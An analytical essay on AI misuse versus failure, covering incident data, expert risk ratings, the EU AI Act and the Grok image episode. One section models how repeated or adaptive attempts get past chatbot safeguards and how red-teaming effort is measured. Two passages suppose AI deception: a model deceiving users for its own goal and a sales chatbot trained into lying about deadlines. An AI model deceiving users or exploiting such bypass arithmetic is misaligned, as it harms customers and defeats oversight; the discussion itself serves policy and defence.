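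Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from an earlier, non-random set of about 200 incidents. To check that they still held, Hoffmann then classified 200 incidents drawn at random. AI failure played a part in 89, far more than any other mechanism. In another 48, somebody meant to do harm, but Hoffmann could not tell whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built for harm, since a fake nude picture, for instance, rarely shows which software produced it.

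Intentional harm therefore accounts for at least 48 of the 200 incidents, or 24%, not counting the cases where Hoffmann could identify the mechanism. Unintentional mechanisms still account for most incidents. On this evidence, frameworks written mainly to prevent failures address the most common problem but neglect intentional harm.

Hoffmann's rule of treating doubtful cases as unintentional lowers the share of incidents classed as intentional. The database's reliance on press reports raises it, because journalists prefer striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that the database has too few cases of integration harm compared with misuse, which has dominated recent debate about generative AI.

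Press reports are an especially poor guide to repression. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows about it and may sue or talk to a reporter. But if a police commander keeps a secret list of protesters, the people on it don't know there is anything to report. Such a case reaches an incident database only if somebody inside the force leaks it, so a low count of secret surveillance cases is very weak evidence that such surveillance is rare.

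Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm, because a single crash gets the same weight as a system that affected thousands of people. Hoffmann discusses one such system, COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 18,000 people and found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

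Attacks on AI systems show the biggest mismatch between documents and incidents. Federal documents mention them more than any other risk, yet Hoffmann found that most of the attacks in the database were experiments by researchers that harmed nobody. Officials may be planning ahead, and companies have reasons to keep real breaches quiet. But the victim of an attack is also the organisation running the system, which makes attacks the easiest kind of deliberate harm for that organisation to take seriously.

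### What researchers list and what experts fear

The 24 risks in the federal study come from a classification in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). *The AI Risk Repository* collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and lists, and codes them by cause, including whether the harm was intentional. The first version, from 2024, classified roughly a third of the risks as intentional and a third as unintentional, and did not classify the rest by intent. People who list AI risks therefore do not seem to overlook deliberate harm.

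But the repository's "intentional" category can include risks that are not misuse, so the share of intentional risks is not the share of misuse. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". If the police chief is practically certain that a year's searches will lead to some wrongful arrests, those arrests could count as intentional in the repository, while Hoffmann would probably count them as AI failures. The intention can also belong to an AI system. A model that deceives its user in pursuit of its own goal would count, even though no person has misused it.

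Severity matters as well as frequency, since a rare harm can be worse than a common one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the same 24 risks would be over the following five years. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

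The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity and the number of federal documents that mention each. The first estimate of catastrophe assumes that governments and companies carry on as they are, and the second assumes that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical efforts | Federal documents, of 684 |
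|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 123 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 251 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 112 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 21 |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Below 10% | 91 |

The five scores are nearly equal, and only cyberattacks and weapons are misuse by definition. False information here means falsehoods that a system spreads inadvertently. Dangerous capabilities can cause harm through malicious people, a misaligned system or plain failure. Competitive dynamics and power centralization are closer to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risks. The experts' ranking therefore doesn't support the idea that misuse is generally worse than failure, or the reverse.

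Political misuse ranked higher among experts' top concerns than in their severity ratings. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose cyberattacks and weapons, 23.5% power centralization, and 22.1% disinformation, surveillance and influence. That last risk was not in the top five for severity, possibly because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern. Their choices may therefore partly reflect what has been in the news. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that experts may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture.

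The probabilities call for some scepticism, since a one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years is an extraordinary claim. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Some of the experts also volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risks than their colleagues. The comparison between risks is probably more reliable than any single probability.

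All of these tallies may also count some repression as bias. In written comments, one expert explained a rating for *unfair discrimination* by citing the use of AI against the Uyghurs, and conceded that intentional discrimination might belong in another category. A coder who made the same choice would count a document about the persecution of a minority under discrimination, not surveillance.

Expert concern and official attention differ most on power centralization. The definition mainly concerns companies and groups that own powerful AI and keep the benefits, so it only partly covers repression. Experts rated the risk almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, and one called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Only one of the 684 federal documents sets out detailed measures against power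 centralization.

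## Why can controls against failure miss someone who intends harm?

Trustworthy-AI frameworks give much more practical help with preventing failures than with stopping people who mean harm. This would matter little if the same controls did both jobs. The argument that they don't rests on four claims:

1. Organisations can estimate failures from how often they have happened before, but an adversary looks for the weak point and adapts.
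2. Accuracy and reliability make a harmful use more effective.
3. Human oversight, documentation and impact assessment depend on the good faith of the organisation that carries them out.
4. Organisations measure risk against a system's intended purpose, so a system with a harmful purpose can pass every test.

The claim about adaptation applies mostly to users and outsiders, who have to get around someone else's controls. The other three claims matter most when the wrongdoer runs the system, as the commander who orders the protest list does.

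### An adversary who adapts

A company can estimate how often its servers will break down by counting past breakdowns. Counting past attacks is a less reliable way to predict new ones, because an attacker might learn what the company expects and plan around it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which are unlikely to work, and chooses the third. The ranking is now wrong because the attacker used it, and the two attacks rated most likely have no chance of happening.

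Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another invented example, an attack on city A would succeed with probability 30% and an attack on city B with probability 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender has the budget to cut that toll to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in each. Because an attack on B is more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis using these correct odds recommends defending B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

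Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who defended conventional methods as a useful first approximation in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) take a middle position in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. In their method, the defender writes down beliefs about the opponent's goals, resources and reasoning, then works out what such an opponent would probably do. They concede that the probability of each action is the hardest quantity to obtain, partly because adversaries hide what they want. Defenders can therefore estimate the risk from an adversary, but past frequency alone is a poor basis for doing so.

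Past frequency is also a weaker guide to AI failures than the first claim assumes. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts wear out at random, whereas software fails systematically because of faults in its design. Ordinary users may rarely enter the input that triggers such a fault, but someone who finds that input can cause the failure at will.

### What a 99% success rate is worth

Suppose a chatbot's safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests. Someone who makes one such request by accident has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, but someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99^100).

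This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one refusal doesn't change the chance that the next attempt will fail. If someone sends the same request 100 times and the safeguard treats it the same way each time, the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 1%. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that a defence that stops one copy of a conventional computer worm usually stops them all, but worries that AI could make attacks varied enough to be independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal would have an even higher chance of success than one making independent attempts.

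Account limits and detection change the figure a great deal.

| Situation, with a safeguard that stops 99% | Chance of getting through at least once |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% |
| 100 independent attempts | 63% |
| A ban after five blocked attempts, one account | 4.9% |
| The same ban, 20 accounts | 63% |
| Up to 100 attempts, with a 5% chance of detection and permanent removal after each blocked one | 17% |
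| 100 independent attempts against two independent safeguards, each stopping 99% | 1% |

A ban works only if people can't easily open new accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which assumes that a provider can link a person's activity across sessions, therefore suggests stronger identity or payment checks. Linking sessions also matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

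The 17% is the chance that a single attacker gets through. If 20 people try, the chance that at least one gets through is about 97%. Lohn's formula for detection would give a single attacker only a 0.6% chance, but it assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts, and lucky attackers need far fewer.

The second safeguard looks like the most worthwhile one in the table, and Lohn's main result is that a few extra layers can offset an enormous increase in independent attempts. Much of this advantage disappears if attackers learn. If an attacker can beat the safeguards one at a time, and each stays beaten, the attacker fails an average of 99 times against one safeguard and 198 times against two, so the second layer only doubles the number of failures. But each failure is a chance to catch the attacker, which makes detection and quick repairs more valuable.

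Real safeguards may block fewer than 99% of attempts. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a safeguard that blocks about 93% of skilled attempts would produce the same result.

Averages can also hide a system's weak point. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) discusses a test of whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses from earlier in a conversation. It revealed none when asked plainly, 51% after the testers showed it one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. The average is 45%, which describes neither the ordinary user's experience nor the attacker's. Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead grade a system by its worst result.

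Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring how much effort it takes to get past safeguards. Testers try to get harmful answers, and the developer records how many hours each success takes. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks. The developer then compares the total with how long would-be wrongdoers are likely to persist. This comparison is a much better test of a safeguard than the share of requests it blocks. However, Clymer and colleagues model novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so their figures wouldn't apply to a police force or an intelligence agency.

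### When a better tool does more harm

No safeguard stops the commander, because the supplier sold the tool to identify people by their faces. Suppose the footage shows 10,000 marchers. If the tool correctly identifies 60% of them, the commander gets 6,000 names; at 95%, the commander gets 9,500. The same improvement that protects robbery suspects from false matches would expose another 3,500 marchers. Reducing the tool's errors on darker-skinned faces would likewise help innocent suspects and put more darker-skinned marchers on the list.

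*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire that takes this to its extreme. A fictional company uses an algorithm to find elderly people with few friends, then collects them with drones and grinds them into food. An audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men in the test data but a far smaller share of most other groups, and only about 1% of some. The engineers gather more data to fix the disparity. The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6% while the rate for every other group rises to between 41% and 57%, which makes the system much fairer by the audit's standard.

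Defences against attack can do similar damage. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes an arms race between a surveillance state and protesters. The protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, and the state installs a defence against that. Eventually the state identifies people by the way they walk. Security engineers would usually call the protesters the attackers. Albert and colleagues also warn that hardening a model can stop people from finding out whether their photos were in its training data, which they might need to know before suing.

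An inaccurate tool doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because it puts people who stayed home on the list, and a government that doesn't mind mistakes will use it anyway. The claim about accuracy is true, but it shows only that good accuracy figures are no evidence that a use is acceptable.

### What a model cannot know

Albert and colleagues observe that a face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make this point about AI models in general. A phishing email may tell someone to open an attachment before a deadline, just as an ordinary work email would. The malicious part is the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would badly hinder honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor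 conclude that defences against misuse must mostly lie outside the model, for example in the filters that scan incoming mail.

*AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* allows some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Because of these exceptions, the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest.

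The protest list raises a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. The police have all the context the software lacks. The commander knows the people in the footage are peaceful marchers, and that is why he wants their names. Moving the defence from the model to the organisation that deploys it therefore achieves nothing here. Somebody else, such as a court or the supplier, has to provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor think misuse is easier to spot from an account's whole history than from a single request, and a supplier that saw thousands of searches from one afternoon's footage could probably guess their purpose. But the supplier would see these searches only if it ran the software for the police or received their logs.

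### Who checks the organisation?

The force might assign an officer to review every match before a name goes on the list. The reviewer would remove the false matches, giving the commander a more accurate list. Khlaaf, who includes "warm body" among the possible roles for a "human in the loop", writes that developers have used such a human to shift accountability and avoid further safety measures.

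In the mulching satire, each victim gets ten seconds to object to a human operator, and relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), extends the satire to language models that developers adapt to different communities' values. In it, a company surveys each community about whom it would like to mulch, discards complaints as outliers and replaces them with answers from a language model. An automated agent sorts the appeals and classes many as "bad faith attempts to avoid mulching". The results table includes dissidents as a group, and the model scores well if it selects them at the rate the community prefers.

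A satire can show that a murderous system could pass these checks, but not how often real organisations abuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more ordinary reason to doubt the checks. A developer that tests thoroughly for misuse may find a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit that it knew of the danger when it released the model, so it is safer for the developer not to look. They recommend that third parties lead such tests.

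This claim is too strong if it treats an organisation as one person. The reviewing officer can refuse to approve the list, and whoever wrote the impact assessment can leak it. A force that has recorded the danger to marchers will also struggle to convince a court that nobody foresaw it. Paperwork written in bad faith can be useful evidence if someone outside the force can obtain it.

### Tests that take the purpose for granted

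Khlaaf objects that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what they intended. For a self-driving car, one intended function might be to get into the correct lane before a turn. To protect people even when the car is working as intended, a separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if this would force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply.

The equivalent for the police tool would be a limit on whom officers may search for. Measuring how accurately the tool matches names to faces will not reveal the need for that limit. Keyes and colleagues make the same criticism at the end of their satire, noting that their audit treated moral problems as matters of implementation. Better data won't fix the trouble with the fictional company, which is that "they're making people into sausage".

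However, their audit covered only fairness, accountability and transparency. The EU guidelines, which rule out the protest list, would also rule out the mulching system because it violates the right to life. A harmful purpose can therefore pass every test in a framework that lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, but not in one with a serious rights requirement.

Whether a rights requirement excludes harmful purposes depends largely on who decides what it means. The company in *Slurry-as-a-Service* lets customers upload their own moral framework, and its certificate confirms only that the model follows the customer's rules. A rights requirement excludes harmful purposes if the organisation can neither choose the rights nor have the final say on whether it complies.

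### Foreseen but not intended

Focusing on people who intend harm can also let careless people escape blame. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) describes a researcher who raises concerns about a city's plan to control traffic from one command centre. The plan would speed up ambulances, but it would also make mass surveillance possible and expose the whole city to a single hack. An enthusiast for the plan ends the discussion by replying that "there are always unintended consequences".

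Parvin and Pollock trace the phrase "unintended consequences" to the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 about *unanticipated* consequences. Later writers replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended", as though the two meant the same. This obscured the harms that people foresee, don't want and cause anyway, such as those caused by the police chief who knows that a year's searches will probably lead to about five wrongful arrests. A supplier can also excuse itself by saying that it only builds the software and that the police are responsible for how it is used. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", which means claiming to be responsible for only a small part of the whole.

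Their story is a composite of conversations they have had, so it doesn't show how common the excuse is. But the distinction is sound, and it limits what we can learn from intent. Intent is useful for choosing controls, because an adversary will look for a way around them and a faulty sensor won't. It is a poor guide to who should answer for the harm, and asking what people could have foreseen makes more sense for that purpose.

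### Which controls carry over?

Several ordinary controls work against both kinds of harm. Search logs help investigators work out how a false match happened, and also show which officer looked up a former partner. Access limits, incident reports and testing also help with both. According to the International AI Safety Report, combining safeguards at several stages, from training to monitoring after release, strengthens protection against both misuse and malfunction.

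Other controls involve a trade-off. Lin and colleagues note that openness about how a system works helps engineers find faults but can also reveal weaknesses to attackers. They also note that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users.

When the deployer is the wrongdoer, most controls depend on someone outside the organisation. If the police keep the only search logs, for instance, the logs may just give them another list of protesters. Albert and colleagues want suppliers to build in logging and reporting, disable tools automatically when they detect misuse, and refuse customers with poor human rights records. They admit that similar voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping governments from abusing commercial spyware.

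| Control | Against failure | Against a hostile user or outsider | Against a deployer that intends harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy and bias tests | Useful | Carry over poorly; the average hides the weak point | Can backfire; the tool finds more of its targets |
| Adversarial testing | Useful for finding rare faults | Carries over if testers try as hard as real attackers | Carries over only if outsiders test for harmful uses by the deployer |
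| Hardening against masks and altered images | Useful when images are poor | Carries over | Can backfire; people lose a way to avoid surveillance |
| Access limits and logs | Useful for tracing errors | Carry over if people can't easily change accounts | Carry over only if an outsider controls access or sees the logs |
| Human review of results | Useful if reviewers have time and authority | Carries over in part; reviewers may notice odd requests | Can backfire by improving the results, unless reviewers can refuse |
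| Impact assessment | Useful | Carries over if it considers hostile users | Does not carry over unless an outsider can reject it or use it as evidence |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Carries over | Carries over only if staff or victims can report to an outsider |
| Limits on purpose, based on rights | Little direct effect | Carry over if the deployer enforces them | Carry over if an outsider enforces them |

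## How does the EU AI Act treat intended harm, foreseeable misuse and accidents?

Most controls work against a deployer that intends harm only if an outsider can enforce them. The EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives outsiders that power because it is binding law and regulators can fine companies that break it. It has no general rule about misuse. Which rule applies depends on the kind of system and on whether the person responsible is the deployer or the *provider*, the Act's term for whoever puts a system on the market or into service under their own name. Some rules depend on what that person intended, and others on what a sensible company would have foreseen.

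### What a provider has to foresee

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its "specific context and conditions". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* lists sales materials, instructions and technical documentation as evidence of that purpose. A provider that advertises a tool for monitoring crowds therefore can't claim a narrower purpose because the manual mentions only robberies. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that a provider should expect, and does not mention the user's motive.

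These definitions matter most for *high-risk* systems, which have to meet the Act's most detailed requirements. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and identifying people by their faces at a distance. The police search tool is high-risk, while an ordinary chatbot or image generator is not.

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must first identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of what it learns after the system goes on sale, and adopt measures to manage the risks.

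Article 9(2)(d), the clause on measures, covers only the risks from the first step, which come from intended use. Read alone, it would let a provider evaluate misuse and then do nothing about it, much as the EU's 2020 assessment list does. Article 9(5) largely prevents this by requiring the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated as far as is technically feasible. But Article 9(3) limits all of Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information.

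The stalking officer is an example of foreseeable misuse, because any supplier can predict that some officers will look up people they know. The supplier can make this harder by requiring a case number for every search. The protest list is within the tool's intended purpose, so it isn't misuse in the Act's sense. The supplier must still consider it, because freedom of assembly is a fundamental right and the first step covers risks from intended use. If the manual restricted searches to suspects in serious crimes, the same list would be misuse, which the supplier must also evaluate. The Act's coverage of rights is an advance on the NIST framework, whose definition of safety leaves them out.

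Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers accidents and attacks. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their behaviour, for example by tampering with the training data. The commander is an authorised user of a working system, so this article does not protect the marchers.

Article 14(5) does more to protect the innocent robbery suspect by requiring two competent people to separately confirm a face-recognition match before anyone acts on it. However, national or EU law can exempt the police if legislators consider the requirement disproportionate.

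### When manipulation is illegal

Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, regardless of safeguards. The first prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A practice must meet all of these conditions to fall under the ban, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

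Suppose an online lender trains a sales chatbot to sell as many loans as possible. Nobody tells it to lie, but in training it learns to tell customers, falsely, that an offer expires in ten minutes. The false deadline is deceptive and stops customers from comparing offers, so some of them take loans they would otherwise have refused. The practice probably meets every condition if the loans leave them with ruinous debts, but probably not if each customer loses five euros.

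The lender's managers could not defend themselves by showing they never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm either.

The word "purposefully" complicates this. If a manipulative technique needed a human purpose behind it, the reference to effects would add little. The European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* focus on what a technique objectively aims to do. On this reading, the ban can cover a system that learns to manipulate from its training data, even if no human designed it to do so. That seems right, since a company could otherwise protect itself by never examining what its system had learned to do.

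Recital 29 makes an exception for distortions of behaviour caused by outside factors that the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee. This standard is closer to negligence than to automatic liability.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the guidelines' example of a subliminal technique is text or images flashed too quickly for viewers to notice but still able to influence them. Such techniques are not always illegal. The European Commission discusses a health chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. Users may suffer some discomfort, but this isn't significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover the chatbot unless it serves a hidden aim, such as selling them expensive products.

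Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is lasting or reversible. Article 5(1)(a) therefore bans causing significant harm through manipulation, rather than manipulation itself. The ban is easier to apply when someone has lost their savings than when they have only been deceived. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

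### Scoring, prediction and faces

Article 5(1)(c) prohibits social scoring by companies as well as governments. It covers scores based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the scores lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. One of the European Commission's examples is a welfare agency that estimates a claimant's risk of fraud from facts such as their spouse's nationality. The prohibition applies regardless of the agency's motive, even if it sincerely wants to catch fraudsters.

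Article 5(1)(d) bans AI predictions of whether a person will commit a crime if they are "based solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force that predicted terrorism from people's age, nationality and type of car would break this rule. But the police may use AI to support an officer's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A force with one such fact could therefore use much the same software legally.

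Article 5(1)(h) restricts real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance as they pass. The police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They also need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority.

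The commander's staff used recorded footage, so the real-time ban does not apply to the protest list. Article 26(10) covers later searches. Police may not use a high-risk system for such searches "in an untargeted way", without any link to a crime, a criminal threat or a missing person. Listing everyone at a peaceful march is almost exactly what this rule forbids. The rule is addressed to the deployer, and it does not depend on whether the supplier approves or the commander thinks the list is right. But unlike the prohibitions in Article 5, it does not apply yet.

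### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose model can write a school essay or a phishing email, so an approach built on intended purpose does not suit it well. The Act sets separate duties for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Systemic risk is risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and seriously damage public safety, fundamental rights or society.

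Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. A code of practice explains how they can comply.

Recital 110 mentions both "intentional misuse" and unintended problems in keeping a model under human control. A provider therefore can't meet Article 55 by preparing only for accidents. It must also consider what hostile users could do, even if its terms of service forbid it. Article 55 covers only systemic risks, which are large in scale, so one officer using a chatbot to stalk a former partner would not qualify, however serious the harm to that person.

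### What applies in December 2026

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its parts were due to apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*).

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 prohibitions in the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
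| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Not in the 2024 Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems such as face recognition and recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

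The European Union attributed the delay to technical standards and many national authorities not being ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

The delay weakens protection against misuse, because suppliers do not yet have to evaluate foreseeable misuse under Article 9, and the police are not yet bound by Articles 14(5) and 26(10). Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Under the 2024 Act, systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A police force that already owns its search tool may therefore be able to draw up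 protest lists for years before Article 26(10) stops it. EU data-protection law already allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, so such lists may well be illegal today under that law.

### Grok: misuse or negligent design?

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or even less. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted many of the altered pictures as public replies, and some of them showed children. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On this view, the episode was misuse, and the users were to blame.

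The case for negligent design is stronger. The users didn't need technical skill or a trick to get round a safeguard. They publicly typed ordinary requests, and the same kind of request kept working. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then in mid-January announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. If it could take those measures in January, it could probably have taken them before launch. The users are still responsible because they intended to make the pictures, even though the company had left them an easy way to do it.

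The AI Act provided little recourse at the time. The Act does not classify image generators as high-risk, so Article 9 would not have applied even without the delay, and Article 5 did not mention sexual images. In January the European Commission opened an investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Two new bans address this kind of case directly. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

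Article 5(1a) divides responsibility by what each party intended or should have foreseen. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material, and accidental generation is exempt.

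The rule for deployers requires what the Model Penal Code calls purpose, while the second rule for providers is close to what it calls negligence. If the second rule had been in force in January, xAI would have struggled to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable once the pictures were filling its own network.

Much of the episode would still have fallen outside the new law. The definition of intimate parts is anatomical, and the European Union expressly excludes partly nude pictures that don't show those parts. The ban on intimate images therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini, even if its purpose is to humiliate her.

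Most users would also fall outside the Act, because Article 3(4) does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons as deployers. Stanciuc's claim that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose is therefore too broad. A teenager who uses an app to undress a classmate would be liable under criminal law, if at all. The Act mainly puts pressure on the supplier.

### Will the ban work?

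For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The association was often loose, such as a search result for content that may never have existed. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that placed links to AI image tools beside the politician's biography or portrait.

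Shultz and colleagues criticize the earlier EU rules for acting only after the harm was done and for relying on victims to find the images. A ban on the tools fixes part of this. But the ban applies to supplying and using AI systems, so it probably doesn't cover a gateway page that links to one. Shultz and colleagues wanted the Omnibus to cover such pages.

On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites were still available in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main safeguard seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

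The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and this person was fictional. But a checkbox is poor evidence of consent, since the person ticking it is usually not the person in the photograph. The European Union expects systems intended for intimate images to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. An expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* similarly wanted the maker of an image to have to prove consent, so that the victim would not have to prove its absence.

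The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. This lower limit makes sense for honest mistakes, but not for a company whose whole business is illegal.

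Regulators may do better by pressing the companies that nudifiers depend on. On 2 December the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they stop these apps from reaching users, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It also published draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Until it finishes them, companies can only guess which safeguards regulators will accept as adequate.

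### Does foreseeable misuse include crime?

The Grok users barely tried to evade anything. It is less clear whether a provider must also plan for someone who knows that a use is forbidden and works to get round the safeguards, because the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse can be read either way.

On the narrow reading, "foreseeable misuse" covers careless and predictable users but not criminals. The term comes from product-safety law, where a typical misuser is a factory worker who reaches past a machine's guard to clear a jam. Recital 65 of the AI Act likewise refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", and Article 15 deals with attackers separately. The European Union's 2026 summary of the risks behind the high-risk rules lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency, but not harmful use by the system's owner.

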